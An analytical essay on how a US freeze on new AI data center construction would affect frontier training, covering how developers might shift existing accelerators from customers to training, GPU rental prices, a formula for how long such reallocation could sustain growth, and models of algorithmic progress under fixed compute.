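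Anthropic's growth also shows, on a small scale, what happens when the supply of compute is fixed. The company buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount it had in any quarter did not depend on demand that quarter. When demand surged, its revenue per dollar of total compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better models and more efficient serving also contributed, so scarcity explains only part of the increase.

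OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan on September 10, 2026, a week after it launched GPT-6 Astra (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Existing subscribers kept their access, and OpenAI continued to sell its cheaper plans and access for software developers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its products, called the pause "the smallest step" that would keep access broad. OpenAI had also stopped new sign-ups for its $20 Plus plan in November 2023.

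The plan OpenAI closed is its most expensive, but it allows 20 times as much use as Plus. If Plus still costs $20, a $200 subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays half as much per unit of use as a Plus subscriber who does the same. OpenAI therefore seems to have started by cutting some of its least profitable demand, which supports the argument that the first accelerators moved would cost less than the average. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided its accelerators that month, so it's unclear whether it also took capacity from research.

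Developers can also reduce use without turning anyone away. In November, OpenAI corrected an error that had undercharged subscribers for using its GPT-6.2 models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. Subscribers then reached their limits up to 40% faster, which meant up to about 29% less work from the same plan. Some users suspected a shortage of compute, but OpenAI called it a billing mistake, and there is no evidence against that. Google warns users that it may temporarily lower Gemini's limits when demand jumps, according to Inc. Russia.

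All these limits affected users, and no developer is known to have canceled a frontier training run in 2026 to serve more customers. That fits the view that developers would favor training under a freeze. But companies have to tell customers about usage limits and don't have to tell anyone when they stop experiments, so the public record probably understates the cuts to research.

### What OpenAI did with paused training capacity

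OpenAI's training pauses could have shown what a developer does with spare accelerators. In August 2026 the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It paused for safety reasons, not because it lacked capacity. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, then paused training of its most capable models again in late September.

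OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed where the accelerators went. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources toward safety, which could mean staff, accelerators or both. OpenAI had a financial reason not to leave the accelerators idle, because 100,000 unused H100-equivalents at $3 an hour each would waste about $100 million in two weeks.

Some of the capacity may have gone to users, judging by changes to ChatGPT's limits. OpenAI removed a five-hour limit on its Work and Codex tools on July 12 and brought it back for Plus subscribers on August 25, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Plus is getting throttled again*. The looser limits overlapped with the pause and ended three days before the large run restarted.

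But OpenAI gave other reasons for restoring the limit. It wanted demand to be more predictable, and it said newer users were using up their weekly allowance in one session without realizing it. It also kept the limit off for its more expensive plans, whose subscribers use the most. If OpenAI had urgently needed capacity back for training, it would probably have limited those subscribers too. The timing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI moved accelerators from training to users and back again.

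### Tenants who hold on and owners who rent out

SemiAnalysis found that cloud customers with GPUs on flexible terms were unwilling to give them up during the shortage in early 2026, even after prices rose, perhaps because they feared they could not get them back. This behavior would slow reallocation under a freeze, when a customer that gave up accelerators might wait years for replacements. A frontier developer would have to offer more than the current value of the customer's work to compensate for that risk.

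SpaceX has done the opposite, renting out capacity it could have used for its own models. According to ITHome, Anthropic might not renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX had begun selling some capacity to other customers for delivery in early 2027. SpaceX's price cuts suggest that it would rather find new customers than leave accelerators idle, and that it didn't see enough value in using them for more of its own training, at least while it could still expand Colossus 2. A frontier developer with a weak business may therefore move capacity away from training when rental prices are high.

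### Chinese buyers under export controls

China is the closest example of what happens to accelerator prices when a law restricts supply while demand keeps growing. The United States bans direct sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so buyers there rely on smuggled servers, older chips and Chinese alternatives. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 22 million yuan ($3 million) a year later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Similar servers sell for $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States.

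At US prices, $3 million would rent such a server continuously for about six years. A buyer would pay that much only if renting was impossible or very unreliable. On November 16, the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. B300 rents in China then rose by nearly 10%, according to one reseller. A reseller in Shenzhen had no B300s to rent or sell, and the best chips he could offer were H200s, H100s and A100s.

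The same rule seems to have lowered prices elsewhere, as data centers in Asia that had lost Chinese customers offered their capacity to American ones. Liquid Compute's price for a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November. Its chief executive attributed the fall to this extra supply, but prices had begun to fall in October, before the rule. Even so, Chinese and foreign prices moved in the directions one would expect from the rule.

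The Chinese prices suggest that some buyers will pay several times the normal price to keep getting new accelerators. Under a freeze, American buyers could do the same for access to existing ones. But the prices come from a few resellers who spoke to journalists, so they may not represent what large companies pay. They also don't show how Chinese developers divide their accelerators between customers and research.

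### How a freeze would change the choice

B300 rents rose 70% in the year to October 2026, although the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If capacity stopped growing while demand continued to rise, rents would probably increase much faster. The opportunity cost of every use of an accelerator, including training, would then rise, and owners would keep older chips running longer. Asianet Newsable reports that rents for every GPU model in one October survey were already 9 to 143% higher than they would be if a chip lost its value steadily over six years.

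Higher rents alone would favor neither serving nor training. A developer would move an accelerator to training only if the resulting model was worth more than the customers the developer gave up. A freeze would make those customers willing to pay more.

It would also raise the value of a better model to a developer with many users. When a developer can't add accelerators, it can increase revenue only by earning more from each one. If it served users with 1 million H100-equivalents and earned $12 an hour from each, a larger training run that led to a model earning 20% more would bring in an extra $21 billion a year. At that rate, the developer could recover $10 to $15 billion of lost revenue in six to nine months.

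For a developer with only 200,000 H100-equivalents serving users, the same improvement would bring in $4.2 billion a year. Recovering the loss would take two and a half to three and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. Such a developer might do better by renting its accelerators to a larger one, as SpaceX has done. High rents could concentrate frontier training in the companies with the most users, even if none of them merged. However, the 20% is only an assumption, and rivals could erase the advantage by releasing equally good models.

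A freeze would also make turning customers away less risky. In an ordinary shortage, a developer that cuts its users' limits may lose them to a rival that is opening new data centers. If nobody could open any, the rival would have to take accelerators from its own research to serve the extra users. It might do so if they paid enough, but it could not use the same accelerators both to serve millions of them and to train a larger model.

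All of these decisions would depend partly on how long companies expected the freeze to last. If they expected it to end within six months, they could delay a large run and keep their customers. If it had no end date, as in the Sanders bill, waiting would be less attractive, and moving capacity from users would become one of the few ways left to train a larger model.

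## How long reallocation could replace new construction

One frontier developer could keep enlarging its training runs at the recent rate for about a year without any new capacity. If several companies pooled 30% of the national stock, growth could continue for nearly two years. Both figures come from the same formula:

years of growth = ln(largest attainable run ÷ present run) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

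Here ln is the natural logarithm. If runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach 25 times their present size in two years, because 5 × 5 = 25 and ln 25 is twice ln 5.

The base case assumes that the computing capacity used by a frontier run grows fivefold a year, starting from the estimated 186,000 H100-equivalents that Grok 4 used over 90 days. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it gave half of them to one run, that run would use 870,000, or 4.7 times as many as Grok 4 used. Reallocation could therefore sustain the growth for 0.96 years (ln 4.7 / ln 5 = 1.54 / 1.61).

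For the pooled case, suppose that the US stock was 11.2 million H100-equivalents, the high end of the estimate for the end of 2025, and that one run could use 30% of it. That run would use 3.4 million, 18 times as many as Grok 4's, and growth could continue for 1.8 years. All five frontier developers together used about that much capacity for development worldwide, so a run of that size would need a joint project or very large transfers from other users.

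A developer can't train on accelerators that a rival or an advertising business controls, so its own fleet is the first limit on the size of a run. After about a year, growth would depend on combining fleets through mergers, joint runs and contract buyouts, which would add only ten months. Even a run on every accelerator in the country would be only 60 times as large as Grok 4's, which is two and a half years of growth.

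The length of time reallocation could cover depends on the logarithm of the available capacity, so errors in the capacity estimates matter less than one might expect. At fivefold annual growth, doubling the capacity adds only five months. If Grok 4 used 114,000 H100s instead of 186,000, a single developer would have enough capacity for 15 months of growth. If a run with a lot of reinforcement learning needs 406,000 H100s, the developer would have enough for less than six months.

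### Slower growth and longer runs

Training runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown even without a freeze on new construction. Larger projects take longer to get from first plans to a finished product, and investors facing uncertain returns on hundreds of billions of dollars will probably fund expansion in smaller steps. If growth slows anyway, a freeze would prevent less growth, and reallocating existing capacity could make up for it for longer.

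The table shows how many years growth could continue. Each row changes only what it names.

| Scenario | One developer, half its fleet | 30% of the US stock pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: fivefold growth, 90-day runs, no new capacity | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3.3-fold growth | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Twofold growth | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 180-day runs | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Nine-month runs | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Newer chips add a third to capacity each year | 1.2 | 2.2 |
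| Owners retire 10% of capacity a year and don't replace it | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Twofold growth, and newer chips add a third each year | 3.8 | 7.1 |

A longer run gets more FLOP from the same accelerators, but Epoch AI found that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. If runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, they will reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). A nine-month run does three times the computing of a 90-day run, which adds about eight months of growth.

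A strict freeze might make even longer runs sensible. A rival that started later would get better methods but no better chips, so it would gain less by waiting. But a nine-month run makes half of the fleet unavailable for serving users or running experiments during that time.

### Swapping and retiring chips

The base case adds no capacity. Every figure in the table would be longer if the law let builders finish sites already under construction. Sites abroad would also extend every figure, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends far less on location than serving users does.

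It is unclear whether the Sanders bill would let owners replace old chips with new ones. If it did, computing capacity would keep growing on the same power supply. OpenAI's computing capacity grew fourfold a year while its power grew threefold, which suggests that better chips add about a third a year to the capacity of a given power supply. Accounting for this in the formula means dividing the yearly growth factor of runs by 1.33 before taking the logarithm.

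The value of swaps depends on how fast developers want their runs to grow. Swaps give a single developer only two and a half extra months at fivefold growth, but more than a year and a half at twofold growth. If runs grew by a third a year or less, swaps alone could supply the capacity for as long as chips kept improving. A freeze that allows swaps would therefore stop the rapid growth of recent years but still permit slow growth.

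If the law also barred owners from replacing broken or worn-out chips, capacity would shrink. At an assumed loss of 10% a year, a single developer would run out of capacity to reallocate three weeks earlier than in the base case. Over five years, though, the same rate would remove about 40% of the stock.

### A freeze in early 2027

The base case describes the end of 2025, and both fleets and runs may have grown a lot since then. OpenAI probably had between 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents by September 2026, if its growth followed its earlier trend or the forecasts for the end of the year. Half of a fleet at the midpoint of that range, 4.5 million, would be 2.25 million.

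If the largest run is still the size of Grok 4's, a developer with 2.25 million accelerators has 12 times as many as that run uses, enough for a year and a half of growth. If runs have instead grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest now needs about 1.2 million, and the same developer has enough for only five more months. No public evidence shows which is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty about the run's size affects the result more than any uncertainty about the size of the stock.

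A later freeze would probably leave less room for reallocation. If the largest run's share of the stock keeps doubling every year, each year of delay removes five months of growth from the pooled case. Pooling would also achieve less, because the leading developers would already have much of the capacity. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

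At that point their growth would have to slow to the world's rate even if construction continued. According to Epoch AI, growing fourfold a year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Some of any slowdown during a long freeze would therefore have happened anyway.

### AI progress when computing capacity stops growing

Developers can improve their models without larger runs, because better algorithms get more capability from each FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

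A run's effective compute is its FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If runs stop growing and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, effective compute grows threefold a year, or about 40% as fast on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead improved 60-fold a year, both before and after runs stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 70% as fast afterward as it had before.

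But efficiency might not keep improving at the same rate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need accelerators. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures progress by "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, developed the measure.

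In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental and training compute grow together at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate too, proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues combine this result with the exponential growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, and conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

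They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are more informative than the dates, because the dates depend on the assumption that time horizons would otherwise keep doubling every seven months.

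The evidence for the model is limited. To test one of its predictions, the researchers compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models within a family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, but the increase leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this test decisive. If the leveling off is real, a compute slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

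The model also treats experimental compute as the only input to research. When the researchers added staff as a second input, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the measure, predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

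A strict freeze is more extreme than the slowdowns in these forecasts, because a developer's compute would stop growing altogether. The equation implies that efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. Suppose β is 1, purely for illustration, and efficiency is improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze begins, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. With constant experimental compute, efficiency would be 2.3 times as high after one year, compared with 3.5 times on the old trend, and 3.5 times as high after two years, compared with about 12 times. A short freeze would therefore lose much less progress than a long one.

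### Algorithms that need scale

Some improvements in algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. The changes they tested within the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved the same proportion of compute at every size and together reduced compute by less than a factor of 10. Switching to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM, reduced the compute needed to reach a modest level of performance by a factor of 8, and a more demanding level by a factor of 29.

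The improvements studied raised efficiency about 3,400-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, which both help more at larger budgets, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. If this is right, some of the gain that earlier studies attributed to better algorithms came from using existing algorithms in larger runs. That part would stop growing when training runs stopped growing.

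Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Scarce compute could also make important methods harder to discover, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. But their largest models had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They didn't test better training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything else introduced after 2023.

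*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most important advances tend to depend on large amounts of compute. It adds that if hardware stopped improving, researchers would probably concentrate on methods that work at any scale. A freeze would leave developers with enough compute for runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they could still test methods at the scale of today's largest models. It would mainly prevent gains that appear only in larger runs.

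Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that Chinese developers and those that release their models openly probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute of their richest rivals, though training on the outputs of better models could narrow the gap several-fold. At fivefold annual growth, a developer whose runs stopped growing would, after 17 months, be using a tenth of the compute that the old trend predicted. Leading developers would also find it harder to catch up under a freeze than today's smaller developers do, because they would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

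### Experiments or a larger run

If OpenAI used half of its fleet for development at the end of 2025, the base case assumes it would stop all its experiments to enlarge the final run. Otherwise, it would have to take accelerators from its users. The formula counts the larger run but not the lost research.

The loss from a single run could be small. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models an international pause in AI research, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the same rule holds for experiments, cutting their compute by three quarters would halve the pace.

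Suppose OpenAI has 870,000 H100-equivalents for development, with 186,000 in the final run and 684,000 in experiments. Quadrupling the run's share would leave 126,000 for experiments, 18% of the earlier number, and research would continue at 43% of its former pace. Over 90 days, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of 51 days of research in return for a run with four times the FLOP. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, those 51 days would have improved it by a little under 20%.

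This looks like a good trade, but the rule is an assumption, and Gan uses it for a scenario with far more capable AI. The estimate also leaves out any synthetic data and reinforcement learning tasks that the larger run would need.

A permanent shift would reduce efficiency much more, because the lost improvements add up. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, long-run efficiency on fixed hardware is proportional to experimental compute raised to the exponent λ/β, and they estimate this exponent at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If staff account for two thirds of the research input, as another estimate they use suggests, the exponent for compute falls to 0.31. The table shows how the shift would affect long-run effective compute under each exponent, compared with keeping the present division.

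| H100-equivalents in the final run | Left for experiments | Effective compute if only experimental compute matters | If staff are two thirds of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186,000 | 684,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 372,000 | 498,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 744,000 | 126,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

If only experimental compute matters, permanently quadrupling the run would leave OpenAI worse off. Its best option would be to roughly double the run, which would raise effective compute by about half. If staff matter more, quadrupling the run would raise effective compute 2.4-fold. These gains equal three to seven months of growth in run size at fivefold a year, compared with almost a year in the base case. The base case therefore describes how large a developer could make one run, but overstates how long reallocation could sustain progress.

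The model is too simple to show what the best split is. If only experimental compute mattered, a developer should give about half of its development compute to final runs, but OpenAI gave them only about a tenth of its development spending in 2024. Perhaps OpenAI could enlarge its runs with little loss. More likely, the rest of that spending included work that the final runs depended on but the model leaves out.

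### Would a freeze limit frontier training?

Some opponents of a moratorium argue that it would hardly slow frontier AI. They expect existing data centers to keep running and companies to put their money into better research using the hardware they have, or into power supplies for when construction resumes. They think even a year-long freeze might delay new capabilities by only months.

The headroom model supports this for a freeze of one year. When a freeze ends, a developer's largest run is behind the old trend by roughly the length of the freeze minus the headroom. With 0.96 years of headroom, a one-year freeze would put it two weeks behind, a two-year freeze about a year and a three-year freeze about two years. OpenAI would have only five months of headroom if runs have kept growing fivefold, and a one-year freeze would then put its largest run seven months behind.

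Lost research would add to these delays. When the freeze ended, half of the developer's fleet would also be committed to one run, and the developer might need its first new accelerators to restart experiments. A one-year freeze could therefore cause delays that occur mostly after it ends.

Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that a moratorium on new data centers might slow growth somewhat but probably wouldn't stop AI development, because companies would build elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Gulf states also want the business.

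Singapore is a weak comparison because it is small and its neighbors could buy the same chips. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Sanders bill's export ban would cut most other countries off from new chips. The Gulf's plans are also modest by frontier standards. Asterisk cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years, while OpenAI alone may have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But a US freeze would give companies a strong reason to expand those plans. Asterisk also warns that long-lasting export controls encourage other countries to develop their own chips, so the ban would probably become less effective over time.

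Supporters of hardware limits start from the claim that growing compute drives AI progress. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that hardware is "the only physical choke point" because data and algorithms spread too easily to control, and controlling how companies allocate their compute is impractical. If the argument about allocation is right, a government that froze construction could not stop developers from moving existing compute to training, and the freeze would limit training only after they had used up that headroom.

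Reallocation could not postpone that limit indefinitely. Construction adds capacity every year, but a developer can move half of its fleet to training only once, and the next fivefold increase has to come from somewhere else. User demand would also make the first move harder to sustain. Epoch AI found that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Still, progress would continue after the limit was reached. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if frontier compute growth slows, because companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. But Epoch was discussing a slowdown in which chips keep improving and the stock keeps growing, so a strict freeze would have a larger effect.

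Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further and argues that once AI systems can do AI research, progress could accelerate without additional hardware. It disputes the main objection, which is that research needs large experiments. If the paper is right, a construction freeze would do little to slow progress once AI systems had taken over the research.

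Whitfill and colleagues assume no such acceleration in their model, so their forecasts can't settle this. Automated researchers would at least increase competition for a fixed stock of accelerators, since they run on the same chips as experiments and training runs. To make up for that, they would have to improve efficiency by more than the experiments they displaced would have. That seems possible, but there is no direct test of it at frontier scale.

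The effect of a freeze also depends on what happens to chips while it lasts. Gan models the opposite policy, in which two countries pause AI research while their computing capacity keeps growing. In his example, a rival that starts six months behind and secretly resumes research needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years, because it has more compute by then. A construction freeze would not increase running capacity this way. But if companies kept buying and storing chips, or installed them abroad, they could expand very quickly once the freeze ended, so it would delay the largest runs by less than its own length.
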